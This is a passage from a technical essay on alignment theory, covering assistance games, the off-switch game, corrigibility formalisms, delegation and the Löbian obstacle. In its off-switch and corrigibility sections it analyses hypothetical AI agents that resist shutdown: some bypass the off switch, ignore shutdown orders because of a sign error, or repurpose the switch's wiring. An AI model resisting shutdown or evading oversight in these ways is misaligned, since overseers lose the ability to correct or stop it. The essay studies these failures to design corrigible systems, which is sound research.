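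Kosoy had already answered the general form of this objection in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. She argues that calling an AI system "aligned", "good" or "safe" makes sense only in a model in which people have more or less well-defined values. The model is an approximation, but so is the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers use without trouble even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. She also gives little weight to experiments in which people choose irrationally. She suspects that many would not replicate, and she notes that people who learn of such a mistake tend to change their behaviour, which suggests that the mistake was never part of what they wanted.

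Her first argument shows that talk of alignment presupposes values, but a utility function is a much stronger assumption. Suppose a woman can't decide between a job as a lawyer and a job as a musician, and an extra 100 dollars a year for the lawyer's job doesn't settle it. No utility function fits her, because if the two jobs had equal utility, the raise would make her prefer the lawyer's job, and if they didn't, she would have had a preference from the start. Yet an adviser who talked her into the lawyer's job without the raise, when she could have had it with the raise, would clearly have served her badly. We can describe her with a set of utility functions and say that she prefers one option to another only when every function ranks it higher. An agent is then aligned with her, at least in a weak sense, if it never picks an option when she prefers another available one.

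Under this weaker model, the adviser could move her from the better-paid lawyer's job to the musician's, and later to the lawyer's job without the raise. She doesn't object to either step, but she ends up 100 dollars a year worse off. The adviser can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down on her behalf. So incomplete preferences need not lead to such losses, but an agent that serves them has to keep track of its past choices, which an agent with a utility function need not do.

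Kosoy's second argument depends on how people respond when someone points out the inconsistency. If a person sees that her choices in Allais's draw break the independence condition and changes one of them, she has recognised a mistake. But if she understands the point and keeps both choices, calling her mistaken is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

The proposal of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doesn't remove the need to infer goals either. A good assistant keeps secrets and tells the truth whatever its user prefers, and a designer can write down such standards without a theory of the user's utility function. But the role also requires the assistant to help the user, and when she asks for something unusual, it has to work out what she is trying to achieve. The people who negotiate the standards also need aims of their own, or they would have nothing to negotiate about.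 These standards do limit the damage that a wrong guess about someone's goals can do.

Kosoy thinks theorists should begin with the simple model of a person as a single agent with one utility function, and give it up only once they understand it well and can see that it is inadequate. She thinks the theory may need to be extended if a person turns out to be several agents or to want different things at different times, though the several agents might also cooperate so well that they act as one. ADAM turns part of the dispute into the mathematical question of whether the utility functions that best explain a person's behaviour roughly agree. For the woman at the bakery, they would have to agree on whether she wants the cake.

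## Alignment as acting on another agent's utility and beliefs

An agent that knows what a person wants still needs beliefs about what each action will lead to before it can choose one for her. The walker's choice about her umbrella, for example, changed with the chance of rain. An assistant that packs her bag may share her dislike of getting wet and still pack what she considers the wrong things, because it expects different weather.

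### Criterion A

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes a definition of alignment that covers both goals and beliefs. Under Kosoy's Criterion A, an AI is approximately aligned when it approximately maximises the expectation of the user's utility function according to the user's own beliefs. If $U$ is her utility function and $\zeta$ her beliefs, a policy $\pi$ meets the criterion to within $\epsilon$ when

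$$\mathbb{E}_{\zeta,\pi}[U]\;\ge\;\max_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}_{\zeta,\pi'}[U]-\epsilon$$

Kosoy calls the part about $U$ axiological alignment. This is roughly what other researchers call outer alignment, which means giving a system the right goal. She calls the part about $\zeta$ epistemic alignment and argues that it implies inner alignment, the absence of hostile agents among the models a system learns.

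Differences between a learning system's beliefs and the user's can expose her to hostile agents. The system starts with many hypotheses and settles on one that fits the evidence. If its starting beliefs are very different from the user's, it may settle on one she would never have accepted, and some hypotheses contain agents with aims of their own. For example, the system might conclude that it is inside a simulation and choose its actions with the simulation's operators in mind, even though it still has her utility function. Or it might be certain that running a program never has side effects, and so run a simulation of a hostile agent that then escapes.

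Kosoy argues that a person deciding which AI to run can judge the candidates only by her own utility function and beliefs, so her rational choice is an AI that meets Criterion A. This ties the AI to the beliefs of someone who knows less than it does, but the AI can still do better than she would, because it starts from her beliefs and then gathers more evidence.

Suppose a farmer thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that her field is too acidic. Spreading lime gains her 10 if she is right and loses her 10 if she is wrong, so by her beliefs it is worth 4, and leaving the field alone is worth 0. Using a machine that can run a free and reliable soil test is worth 7 by the same beliefs, because it will spread lime only if the soil is too acidic. If the test shows that it isn't, the machine leaves the field alone, which goes against her current opinion but is what she would have wanted when she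 chose the machine.

The farmer's mistakes do more harm when evidence can't correct them. If she is certain that the laboratory fakes its results, a machine with her beliefs will ignore the test and spread the lime. Evidence may also come too late. Kosoy calls an action with irreversible consequences a "trap". If one of two treatments would ruin the field for good, and the machine can only find out which by trying one, its starting beliefs determine what it does.

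A machine with more accurate beliefs would serve the farmer better in both cases. But when she chooses a machine, she can only use her own beliefs to judge whether its beliefs are more accurate than hers or just different. Criterion A is therefore a good test of which machine she should agree to run, but a weaker measure of how well the machine has served her. The criterion also prevents the machine from raising its score by talking her into new goals or beliefs, provided $U$ and $\zeta$ are the ones she has when she switches it on.

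### Assistance games

Criterion A doesn't explain how the machine comes to know $U$. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the machine's ignorance as part of the problem it has to solve. The paper describes two flaws in the simpler plan of inferring a person's reward function from her behaviour and giving it to a robot. First, a robot that watched her get her morning coffee would learn to want coffee for itself, when it should want her to have coffee. Second, the plan assumes that she acts as if nobody were watching, but making her coffee as efficiently as possible would teach the robot less than also showing it where she keeps the spare beans.

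Their alternative, now usually called an assistance game, has two players, a person $H$ and a robot $R$. The reward function $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$ depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter $\theta$ representing what the person wants. She knows $\theta$. The robot knows only the probability of each possible $\theta$, and both players know this. At each step they act simultaneously, see each other's action and receive the same reward. The value of a pair of policies is the expected total reward, discounted as before. The robot thus maximises the expectation of the person's actual reward under a prior that she shares, which makes both halves of Criterion A true by assumption.

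The solution is the pair of policies with the highest value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is the best the person and the robot could do if they agreed on a plan before the person learned $\theta$. In practice nobody can program the person, and if several pairs are equally good, she may follow her policy from one pair while the robot follows its policy from another.

The person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even though neither gets a bonus for doing so. The robot's reward depends on $\theta$, so it gains from any observation that leads it to a better choice, and the person gains from helping it. In one example, the person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple is worth $1-\theta$, and the robot starts with a uniform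 prior over $\theta$ between 0 and 1.

If $\theta$ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples. If she makes what she likes best, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that $\theta$ is below a half, guesses 0.25 on average, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own work is worth only 1, but the robot can infer that she likes both about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own work and gains 4.1 from the robot's. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth $92(1-\theta)$, and the mixed plan is always worth 51, so she should make one of each whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. Averaged over all values of $\theta$, this raises the total only from 69 to about 69.3, because most preferences are strong enough for the ordinary demonstration to reveal.

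Teaching made more difference in a simulated navigation task. A demonstrator that maximised its own reward went straight to the best spot on a map and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. A demonstrator that chose its route to inform the robot visited both of the good areas. Over 500 random reward functions, the robot had lower losses after the informative demonstrations. It also learned best when it assumed that the demonstrator made some mistakes. If it expected perfection, many reward functions predicted the same route, and it could learn nothing from the route if it expected random movement.

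A person who acts as if she were alone can leave the robot uncertain about her goal even if she never makes a mistake. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves this for cases in which every action that is best for one goal is also best for another. Suppose a guest either wants apple juice or would be equally happy with apple or orange, and the robot thinks the two equally likely. If she takes apple, the robot's probability that she specifically wants apple rises only to 2/3, because she would also have taken it half the time if she had no preference. The paper proposes that the person choose with the robot's inference in mind and that the robot interpret her choice accordingly. It also gives conditions under which one round of this reasoning is enough to recover an optimal solution to the whole game.

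### Solving a large assistance game

Games with hidden information can be very hard to solve because each player may have to reason about everything the other has seen. In an assistance game, however, only $\theta$ is private, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to turn the search for the best pair of policies into a problem for a single decision-maker. They proved that some optimal robot policy depends only on the current state and the robot's beliefs about $\theta$. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) exponentially reduced the computation needed and dropped the assumption that the person is rational. But for years, researchers solved only small games, with fewer than 20 possible goals.

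*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces an assistance game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. In a version of the video game Minecraft, a person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The site is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. Each correct change to a block earns both players a point, and each incorrect change loses them one. The assistant needs to know little about the blueprint to help dig the foundation, but a lot to add decorations.

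PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed at this. Early in training, the assistant's clearest signal was that placing or breaking a block usually lost a point, so it learned to do almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues then rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. This helped slightly, but they warn that such an assistant could gain by stopping the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

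AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. It adapts AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's network suggests moves and estimates how good a position is. AssistanceZero's network also predicts which block belongs at each location in the finished house and what the person will do next. Without both predictions, the assistant can't use the search to work out what reward a move will earn or what the site will look like afterwards.

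Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants on 1,000 episodes with houses not used in training. The partner was a program that imitated human players.

| Assistant | House completed | Partner's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The assistant did equally well when it acted without searching, so its advantage did not come from extra computation during play.

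An assistant trained with an unrealistic partner may be useless to real people. To build a realistic model of people, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five of them building houses over 18 episodes. In ten minutes, people building alone completed 80 per cent of a house. A model trained only to maximise reward completed 99 per cent but predicted people's actions badly, while one trained only to imitate people predicted well but completed 41 per cent. A model that combined imitation with search completed 75 per cent, and Laidlaw and colleagues used it to train the final assistant. With this model as its partner, AssistanceZero saved about 65 actions per house, compared with about 4 for an assistant trained to imitate a human expert.

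They then had people build the same house under four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitation-trained assistant and with a human expert. On a scale of 1 to 5, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. AssistanceZero also reduced the number of building actions participants needed. When it built a wall too high and a participant broke one or two of the extra blocks, it often removed the rest.

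This is good evidence that uncertainty over an enormous number of goals doesn't necessarily make an assistance game unsolvable. It is weaker evidence about whether the framework suits people's real goals, because the game assumes that the person knows $\theta$ exactly, and here the experimenters gave $\theta$ to every participant as a blueprint.

### The off-switch game

A robot that is trying to learn what a person wants should also take into account her attempts to stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this in a very small assistance game. The robot has a plan, and only the person knows its value $U$ to her. The robot can carry out the plan without giving her a chance to stop it, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

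Suppose the robot thinks the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth $0.6\times10-0.4\times20=-2$. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is worth 6, because she lets the good plan through and stops the bad one. If she judges wrongly a fifth of the time, waiting is worth $0.6\times0.8\times10-0.4\times0.2\times20=3.2$. The second column of results is for a robot that is more confident in its plan.

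| Robot's choice | Plan good with probability 0.6 | Plan good with probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −2 | 8.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a perfect judge | 6 | 9.5 |
| Wait for a judge who errs a fifth of the time | 3.2 | 7.4 |

With a perfect judge, the robot never does better by avoiding her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is

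$$\Delta=\min\big\{\mathbb{E}[U\mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\;\mathbb{E}[-U\mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\big\}$$

This is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. In the example it is 6 in the first case and 1 in the second, and it shrinks towards zero as the robot becomes certain. The robot waits because the person's decision carries information about $U$. If she pressed the switch at random, the value of waiting would be a weighted average of the values of acting and switching off, so it could never exceed the larger of the two.

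If the judge errs a fifth of the time, a robot with 0.95 confidence in its plan acts at once, because the expected utility is 8.5 for acting and 7.4 for waiting. The robot waits for this judge only when its confidence is between 1/3 and 8/9. Below that range it switches itself off, and above that range it acts without waiting. At 0.95, it would wait only for someone who errs less than about 9.5 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to put an off switch within the child's reach.

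People usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a person whose chance $\pi(U)$ of letting the plan go ahead rises smoothly with its value. If the robot's beliefs about $U$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{d\pi}{dU}\right]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

where $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the value of her information, which is high if the robot is uncertain and her decision responds strongly to $U$. The second is what her interventions would cost if they had nothing to do with $U$. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and kinds of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch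 problem as a signalling game*, find with other models of imperfect reasoning that an AI leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's utility.

A robot that overstates its uncertainty learns too little from what it sees and makes worse proposals, so designers should not make it as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty reduced its value more when it had more plans to choose from.

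In the example, the person also expects to do better when the robot bypasses her at 0.95, if that figure is right. The game therefore gives a good reason to defer only if the robot's confidence can be trusted. The game also leaves out other ways of learning about $U$. A robot that had one might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

### When the robot's model is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a programmer's mistake can make a robot ignore a person's recommendation. The robot chooses between a safe job worth 1 and a risky one worth $2-52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. There is a 10 per cent chance that the programmer typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The faulty robot then values the risky job at either 2 or 54, so it takes that job whatever the person recommends.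 If $\theta$ is 1, she loses 50. This happens in only 5 per cent of cases, but it contributes −2.5 to her average payoff, which is about −1.05 even if every other case goes as well as it can.

An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot's reward function ranks the risky job above shutdown for either value of $\theta$. The robot treats an order to shut down as evidence about $\theta$, but no such evidence could persuade it to obey. This is consistent with the theorem about perfect judges, which requires the robot to give some probability to the plan being bad. Under Criterion A, the fault is a failure of axiological alignment. Carey notes that a mistaken prior would cause the same problem.

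If the programmer instead hard-codes the robot to obey a shutdown order, the person can get an average of 0.9 by recommending the safe job and then ordering a shutdown if the robot starts the risky one. But if the faulty robot can reach the risky job by a route that gives her no chance to order a shutdown, it takes that route, and the average is negative again.

Carey mainly argues that people want an off switch for cases in which other precautions have failed, so a guarantee that holds only if the programmers got the prior and the reward function right is no substitute for one. Defenders of assistance games can reply that a robot should also be uncertain about the form of its own reward function, so that it considers the possibility of a sign error. Carey answers that a robot can't reason about every possible value function, so its designers will need approximations, which can also contain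 mistakes.

In "Off-Switching Not Guaranteed" (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth questions the theorem even for a robot without bugs. He argues that an AI might not value learning, and that even if it does, it might not be certain that it will learn people's actual preferences. The off-switch theorem relies on the same reasoning as the result that free information never lowers expected utility, and that result doesn't cover agents that don't maximize expected utility. For instance, a robot that judges each option by its worst outcome would switch itself off rather than wait for the judge who errs a fifth of the time, because waiting could still end in −20. With a perfect judge, even this robot would lose nothing by waiting, because the result would be at least as good as the alternatives whatever the plan is worth. Neth's second doubt therefore seems more serious, since real people press switches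 for many reasons besides the value of a plan.

### When the person and the robot know different things

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that a robot may bypass a perfectly rational person whose goals it fully shares.

In their main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version its deletion code is written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following:

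| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the person can't tell which code it has. Her best policy is then to stop it on version 1.0 and allow it on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. They do better if the assistant runs old code at once and waits only with new code. Old code does little damage on the wrong system, and the person now knows that a request for permission means new code. The average payoff rises to 7/4, and no other pair of policies does as well. If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could decide every case correctly, and the average would be 2.

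Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer to the person without loss if she knows everything relevant that it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that she knows. They also prove that the assistant sometimes defers less as the person learns more, contrary to what the first two results might suggest.

A variant of the file example shows how. It adds a version 0, on which either kind of code loses 1. On version 1, old code is worth 3 and new code −5, and on version 2, old code is worth 1 and new code 6. The six combinations are equally likely. If the person can tell only whether she has version 0, the best policy is for the assistant always to wait and for her to stop it on version 0, which yields an average of 5/6. If she can tell all three versions apart, the best policy is for the assistant to run old code at once and ask only about new code,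 which yields an average of 3/2. Her better knowledge is most useful for decisions about new code, and she can use it fully only if she can infer from a request that the code is new.

Limited communication can also reduce deference. All these results concern a single decision and a rational person whom the AI can consult without penalty. They show that designers can't rely on people being better informed to make an AI defer, and that insisting on deference can make the person worse off.

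### Corrigibility as a separate target

In the off-switch game, the robot defers to the human because of its goals and beliefs, and stops deferring when they change. Some researchers would rather require corrigibility, the acceptance of correction or shutdown, in its own right.

Soares, Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to formalise this property in a 2015 paper, "Corrigibility". Carey summarises their requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. It should want to shut down if someone presses the button, and have no incentive to prevent this or to press the button itself. It should also create other agents only if they obey shutdown commands.

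An obvious approach is to pay the agent for shutting down. If the payment is too small, it protects itself from the button, and if it is too large, it shuts down when it should be working. Soares and his co-authors studied a payment that falls exactly in between. Let $U_N$ be the agent's normal utility function and $U_S$ one that rewards shutting down. The agent receives $U_N$ if nobody presses the button, and otherwise

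$$U_S+\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{not pressed}]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid\text{pressed}]$$

The last two terms compensate the agent for whatever utility it expects to lose when someone presses the button. An agent that expects a utility of 100 from its normal work and 1 from shutting down gets a bonus of 99. It then expects 100 either way, so it has no reason to cause or prevent a press.

The flaw is that the agent also has no reason to keep the button working. If it could gain even a hundredth of a point by using the button's wiring for something else, it would. Carey constructs two games that differ only in whether avoiding the button slightly lowers or raises the faulty robot's utility. The robot lets the person shut it down in the first game, but in the second it avoids the button and the person loses. For the same reason, the agent has no incentive to give its successors a button. Carey also considers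 keeping the agent exactly indifferent at all times, but then its preferences often don't determine what it does. If it left every such choice to the person, it would have to ask her about nearly everything.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes changing which outcomes the agent compares. His POST-agents have "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. Such an agent may prefer a good day's work to a bad one, but it has no preference between any one-day run and any three-day run. Its preferences are incomplete, like those of the woman who could not choose between law and music. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is:

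$$\sum_{\ell} w_\ell\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid \text{length }\ell,\pi]$$

with weights $w_\ell$ that its actions can't change.

Suppose the agent expects a utility of 2 from a short run and 10 from a long one, each with a probability of one half. Blocking the button would lower its utility by 1 but make a long run 99 per cent likely. An ordinary agent blocks the button because this raises its expected utility from 6 to 8.92. A POST-agent that weights the two run lengths equally leaves the button alone, because blocking would lower its weighted average from 6 to 5. It would make the same choice with any other positive weights.

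The argument holds only if resistance has some downside for the agent. If blocking the button gained it a point at every length, the POST-agent would block it, just as Carey's indifferent robot did. Thornley expects resistance to have at least a small downside, which is reasonable for most ways of fighting a shutdown, but less so for removing a part that is useful elsewhere. An agent that ignores how likely each length is also has no reason of its own to spend effort preventing an accident that would end its run early.

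Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist, replaces the single utility function with five that are strictly ranked. The agent must first defer to the person, then preserve her ability to switch it off, then tell the truth, then avoid irreversible effects, and only then pursue its task. Each function is bounded, and the weights are so far apart that no success at the task can make up for a failure higher in the ranking. No gain from using the button's wiring elsewhere can therefore outweigh the loss of the switch. Nayebi proves that the optimal policy is corrigible in the partially observable off-switch game, however rational the person is, and extends the result to many steps and to agents that the first agent creates. He also bounds how often the agent fails if it has learned its utility functions imperfectly or plans with some error.

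One objection is that an agent with ranked priorities might never get to its task. It considers its second priority only when its options tie on the first, and exact ties would be rare because, in an uncertain world, almost any action changes the probability of some future failure to defer. Nayebi replies that the safety functions test the current step and don't depend on long predictions. The agent satisfies the first one by waiting for approval, and it can act once the person approves. The remaining difficulty is building an agent that judges safety only by the current step but plans far ahead in its work.

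Kosoy is pessimistic about this approach. She doesn't consider corrigibility a very natural concept, so she expects it to be hard to formalise and build, though she thinks some weak versions may be feasible. Nayebi's result suggests that a formal version is possible, but its guarantee has drawbacks. In the file example, an assistant that always waits gets an average of 1 instead of 7/4. If the person in the game is the toddler on the way to preschool, the car must wait for the toddler's permission.

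## When an agent can trust another agent to act for it

A person has to decide whether to give an agent a task before she worries about whether it will defer to her. She may be unsure what it wants, what it knows and what it can do. People don't usually insist on perfect agreement before delegating. For example, many let a financial adviser manage their savings, although they would rather not pay his fees, because they expect his knowledge to earn them more than he charges.

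*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to calculate whether a principal should delegate to an agent. The calculation depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and its "reach", meaning the options open to it. It uses only what the principal believes before delegating, whereas delegation games measure what principals lose once their agents are acting.

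### Handing over every decision

Suppose first that the agent shares the principal's utility function and differs only in its beliefs. Let $S$ be whatever the agent would choose from a set of options. She should be willing to hand over any decision at all if, by her own beliefs $\pi$, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[S]\ge\mathbb{E}_\pi[O]$ for every set of options and every option $O$ in it. The philosopher Kevin Dorst and his colleagues proved in 2021 that this holds exactly when she "totally trusts" the agent:

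$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X\mid \mathbb{E}(X)\ge t]\ge t$$

for every quantity $X$ and every number $t$, where $\mathbb{E}(X)$ is the agent's own expectation of $X$. For example, if she learns that the agent expects a field to yield at least 5 tonnes of wheat, she must come to expect at least 5 tonnes herself.

Without this, she could do better by choosing for herself. Suppose she would expect only 4 tonnes after hearing the agent's forecast, and the choice is between the field's harvest and 5 tonnes for certain. The agent takes the harvest whenever it expects 5 tonnes or more, and in those cases she expects to get a tonne less than if she had taken the certain 5 tonnes.

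Total trust doesn't require the trusted agent to be certain of anything. Suppose a principal thinks a tossed coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, and she can bet on either side to win or lose 1. The agent has glimpsed the coin, and gives heads a probability of 0.8 if it shows heads and 0.1 if it shows tails. The principal expects to gain nothing by betting on her own, but she expects to gain 1 by letting the agent bet for her, because it would always choose the right side.

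The condition becomes much harder to meet when the agent's values may differ too. Call the agent's beliefs and utility function together its profile. Herrmann and colleagues assume that the agent knows its own profile, and that the possible acts include every combination of the form "do this if some event holds, and that otherwise". With two further technical conditions, they prove that she can rationally hand over every decision if and only if, for all acts $a$ and $b$ and every state of the world $\omega$,

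$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[u(a)\mid[\omega]]>\mathbb{E}_\pi[u(b)\mid[\omega]]\;\Rightarrow\;\mathbb{E}_\omega[V_\omega(a)]>\mathbb{E}_\omega[V_\omega(b)]$$

Here $[\omega]$ is the event that the agent has the profile it has in $\omega$, $u$ is her utility function, $V_\omega$ is the agent's, and $\mathbb{E}_\omega$ is the expectation under the agent's beliefs. Whenever she would prefer $a$ to $b$ after learning the agent's profile, the agent must also prefer $a$.

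The proof uses any disagreement to construct a decision that she should keep. Suppose the agent would choose $b$ under some profile, while she would choose $a$ if she knew that profile. The proof constructs two options that give the same result under every other profile, but under this one the first leads to $a$ and the second to $b$. The agent would pick the second, and she expects to do better by picking the first herself. One disagreement under a profile she considers possible, however unlikely, is therefore enough to rule out handing over every decision.

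### Handing over one kind of decision

Few real tasks include options built around a disagreement in this way, so she can often hand over one kind of decision to an agent she shouldn't trust with all of them. In one of the paper's examples, someone will offer her a bet on rain at a price $x$ she doesn't know yet. If she takes the bet, she gains $1-x$ if it rains and loses $x$ if it doesn't. She gives rain a probability of 0.5. The agent will give it either 0.6 or 0.4, but she thinks it's so underconfident that 0.6 means certain rain and 0.4 means certain sunshine.

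Whatever the price, she does at least as well letting the agent decide as deciding herself. They still disagree, though. If the price is 0.9 and the agent's figure is 0.6, the agent turns down a bet that she would accept if she knew that figure.

For a kind of decision that comes up in many versions, Herrmann and colleagues average over the versions that she expects to meet. Each decision is a gamble $g$, which pays her $g_\omega$ in state $\omega$ if she accepts it and nothing if she refuses. It is a mistake to accept a gamble that turns out to lose or to refuse one that would have won, and the mistake costs $|g_\omega|$. If $D$ is the set of gambles that a decision-maker accepts and $\mu$ gives the probability of meeting each one, the expected loss is

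$$\mathcal{L}(D)=\sum_\omega \pi(\omega)\int_{\text{mistakes of }D\text{ in }\omega}|g_\omega|\,d\mu(g)$$

A principal should hand over a decision to an agent if the agent's expected loss is no greater than her own. If both would face the same gambles, this is equivalent to comparing their expected payoffs.

A misaligned agent can be worth using. For example, Alice can open a box or leave it shut. The box contains −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars with equal probability, and leaving it shut pays nothing. Opening it loses 12.50 dollars on average, so on her own she leaves it shut and gets zero. Bob can first look into another box and learn one of the three amounts that hers doesn't contain. But to him, a gain or loss of $x$ dollars counts as a gain or loss of $\sqrt{x}$, so the four amounts are worth −20, 5, 10 and 15.

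| Amount Bob rules out | His average utility from opening | What he does | Alice's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −400 | 10 | Opens | 116.67 |
| 25 | 1.67 | Opens | −25 |
| 100 | 0 | Leaves it shut | 0 |
| 225 | −1.67 | Leaves it shut | 0 |

Each row is equally likely, so Alice gets about 22.92 dollars on average if Bob decides. An agent with Bob's information and Alice's values would also leave the box shut in the second row, which would raise her average to 29.17 dollars. Bob's information is therefore worth 29.17 dollars to her, which is more than the 6.25 dollars his misalignment costs her, so she should let him decide.

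Bob's information protects Alice from the large loss. Herrmann and colleagues credit his risk aversion, but the table shows the opposite. The square root shrinks the loss of 400 along with the gains, which is why he opens the box in the second row when she wouldn't. They are also wrong to recommend that Alice use Bob for a fee of 50 dollars, because she would lose about 2 dollars on average if she paid only when he opened the box, and about 27 if she always paid.

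Misalignment can also outweigh better information. In another example, the box contains −5, 3 or 8, and Alice expects 2 if she always opens it. An agent with her values who could rule out one amount would earn her 2.33 on average. Bob has the same information as that agent, but opening the box brings him either 4 more or 3 less than it brings her, with equal probability. This changes his choices enough to lower her average to 1.92, slightly less than she expects on her own, so she should keep the decision.

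The options an agent can reach can matter more than its values or knowledge. Suppose Alice and Bob have identical beliefs and goals, but Alice will come across one of three boxes and Bob will come across one of five. If his two extra boxes are good, she can gain by sending him. In the paper's example, her average payoff rises from 0.67 to 1.9. If Bob's worst option is better for Alice than her own best one, she gains even if he deliberately picks the worst. But delegation can be disastrous if Bob has options that are much worse for Alice than any of her own.

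For agents with different reach, Herrmann and colleagues subtract the expected winnings from the expected loss and recommend whoever has the lower score. This rule can go wrong because it counts a missed win against an agent even when the principal never had a chance of that win. Suppose Alice would always find a box that contains 1. Half the time, Bob finds a box that contains 4. The rest of the time, he finds a box that is equally likely to contain 10 or −20, and sensibly leaves it shut. He earns 2 on average and she earns 1, but his score is 0.5 and hers is −1, so under this rule she should keep the decision. Comparing the expected payoffs directly avoids this error.

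### A successor that the agent can't predict

Alice can work out what Bob will do given each thing he might learn. An agent that builds or approves a more capable successor can't do the same, since it would have to be as clever as the successor. But a chess player who can't predict a much better player's moves may still be confident that the better player will win, because she knows what he is trying to do and how good he is at it. An agent has to judge its successor in the same general way, from what it knows about how the successor chooses.

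In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff proposed that any theory of self-modifying agents must let an agent approve a successor without knowing exactly what the successor will do. They called this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport define trust to fit this principle in *Understanding Trust* (2025). One agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to make any of a particular set of modifications to the other. The two may be the same agent at different times. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is never motivated to change them, so they repeat from one version of the agent to the next like tiles across a floor.

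Demski and colleagues also apply the definition to people. The question of whether a person can justifiably trust an AI's decisions is a version of the alignment problem. In the other direction, an AI that trusts a person does not want to interfere with her decision to shut it down.

### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied an agent that takes an action $b$ only if it can prove $b\to G$ in a formal theory $T$, such as ordinary arithmetic, where $b\to G$ means that the action leads to the agent's goal $G$. The agent is considering a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory but can find much longer proofs. The agent can't foresee which action the successor will take, but it knows that the successor will first have proved that the action leads to $G$.

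Write $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$". To get from "the successor will have a proof" to "the successor will reach the goal", the agent needs to prove, for every possible action $b$,

$$\Box(b\to G)\;\to\;(b\to G)$$

If $T$ proves that whatever it proves about actions is true, then an agent that relies on $T$ would approve any action, even burning down the laboratory. By Löb's theorem, if $T$ proves $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$, then $T$ proves $\varphi$. When $\varphi$ is $b\to G$, this means $T$ proves that every action $b$ leads to the goal $G$.

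The proof of Löb's theorem is short. Suppose $T$ proves $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$. We can construct a statement $\psi$ equivalent to "if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$".

1. Assume that $T$ proves $\psi$. Then $T$ proves "if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$".
2. $T$ can also check its own proof of $\psi$, so it proves that it proves $\psi$. Together with step 1, this means that $T$ proves $\varphi$.
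3. By the original supposition, $\varphi$ is then true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$. But that is $\psi$ itself, and $T$ can carry out this whole argument, so $T$ proves $\psi$.
5. $T$ therefore proves that it proves $\psi$, and so it proves $\varphi$.

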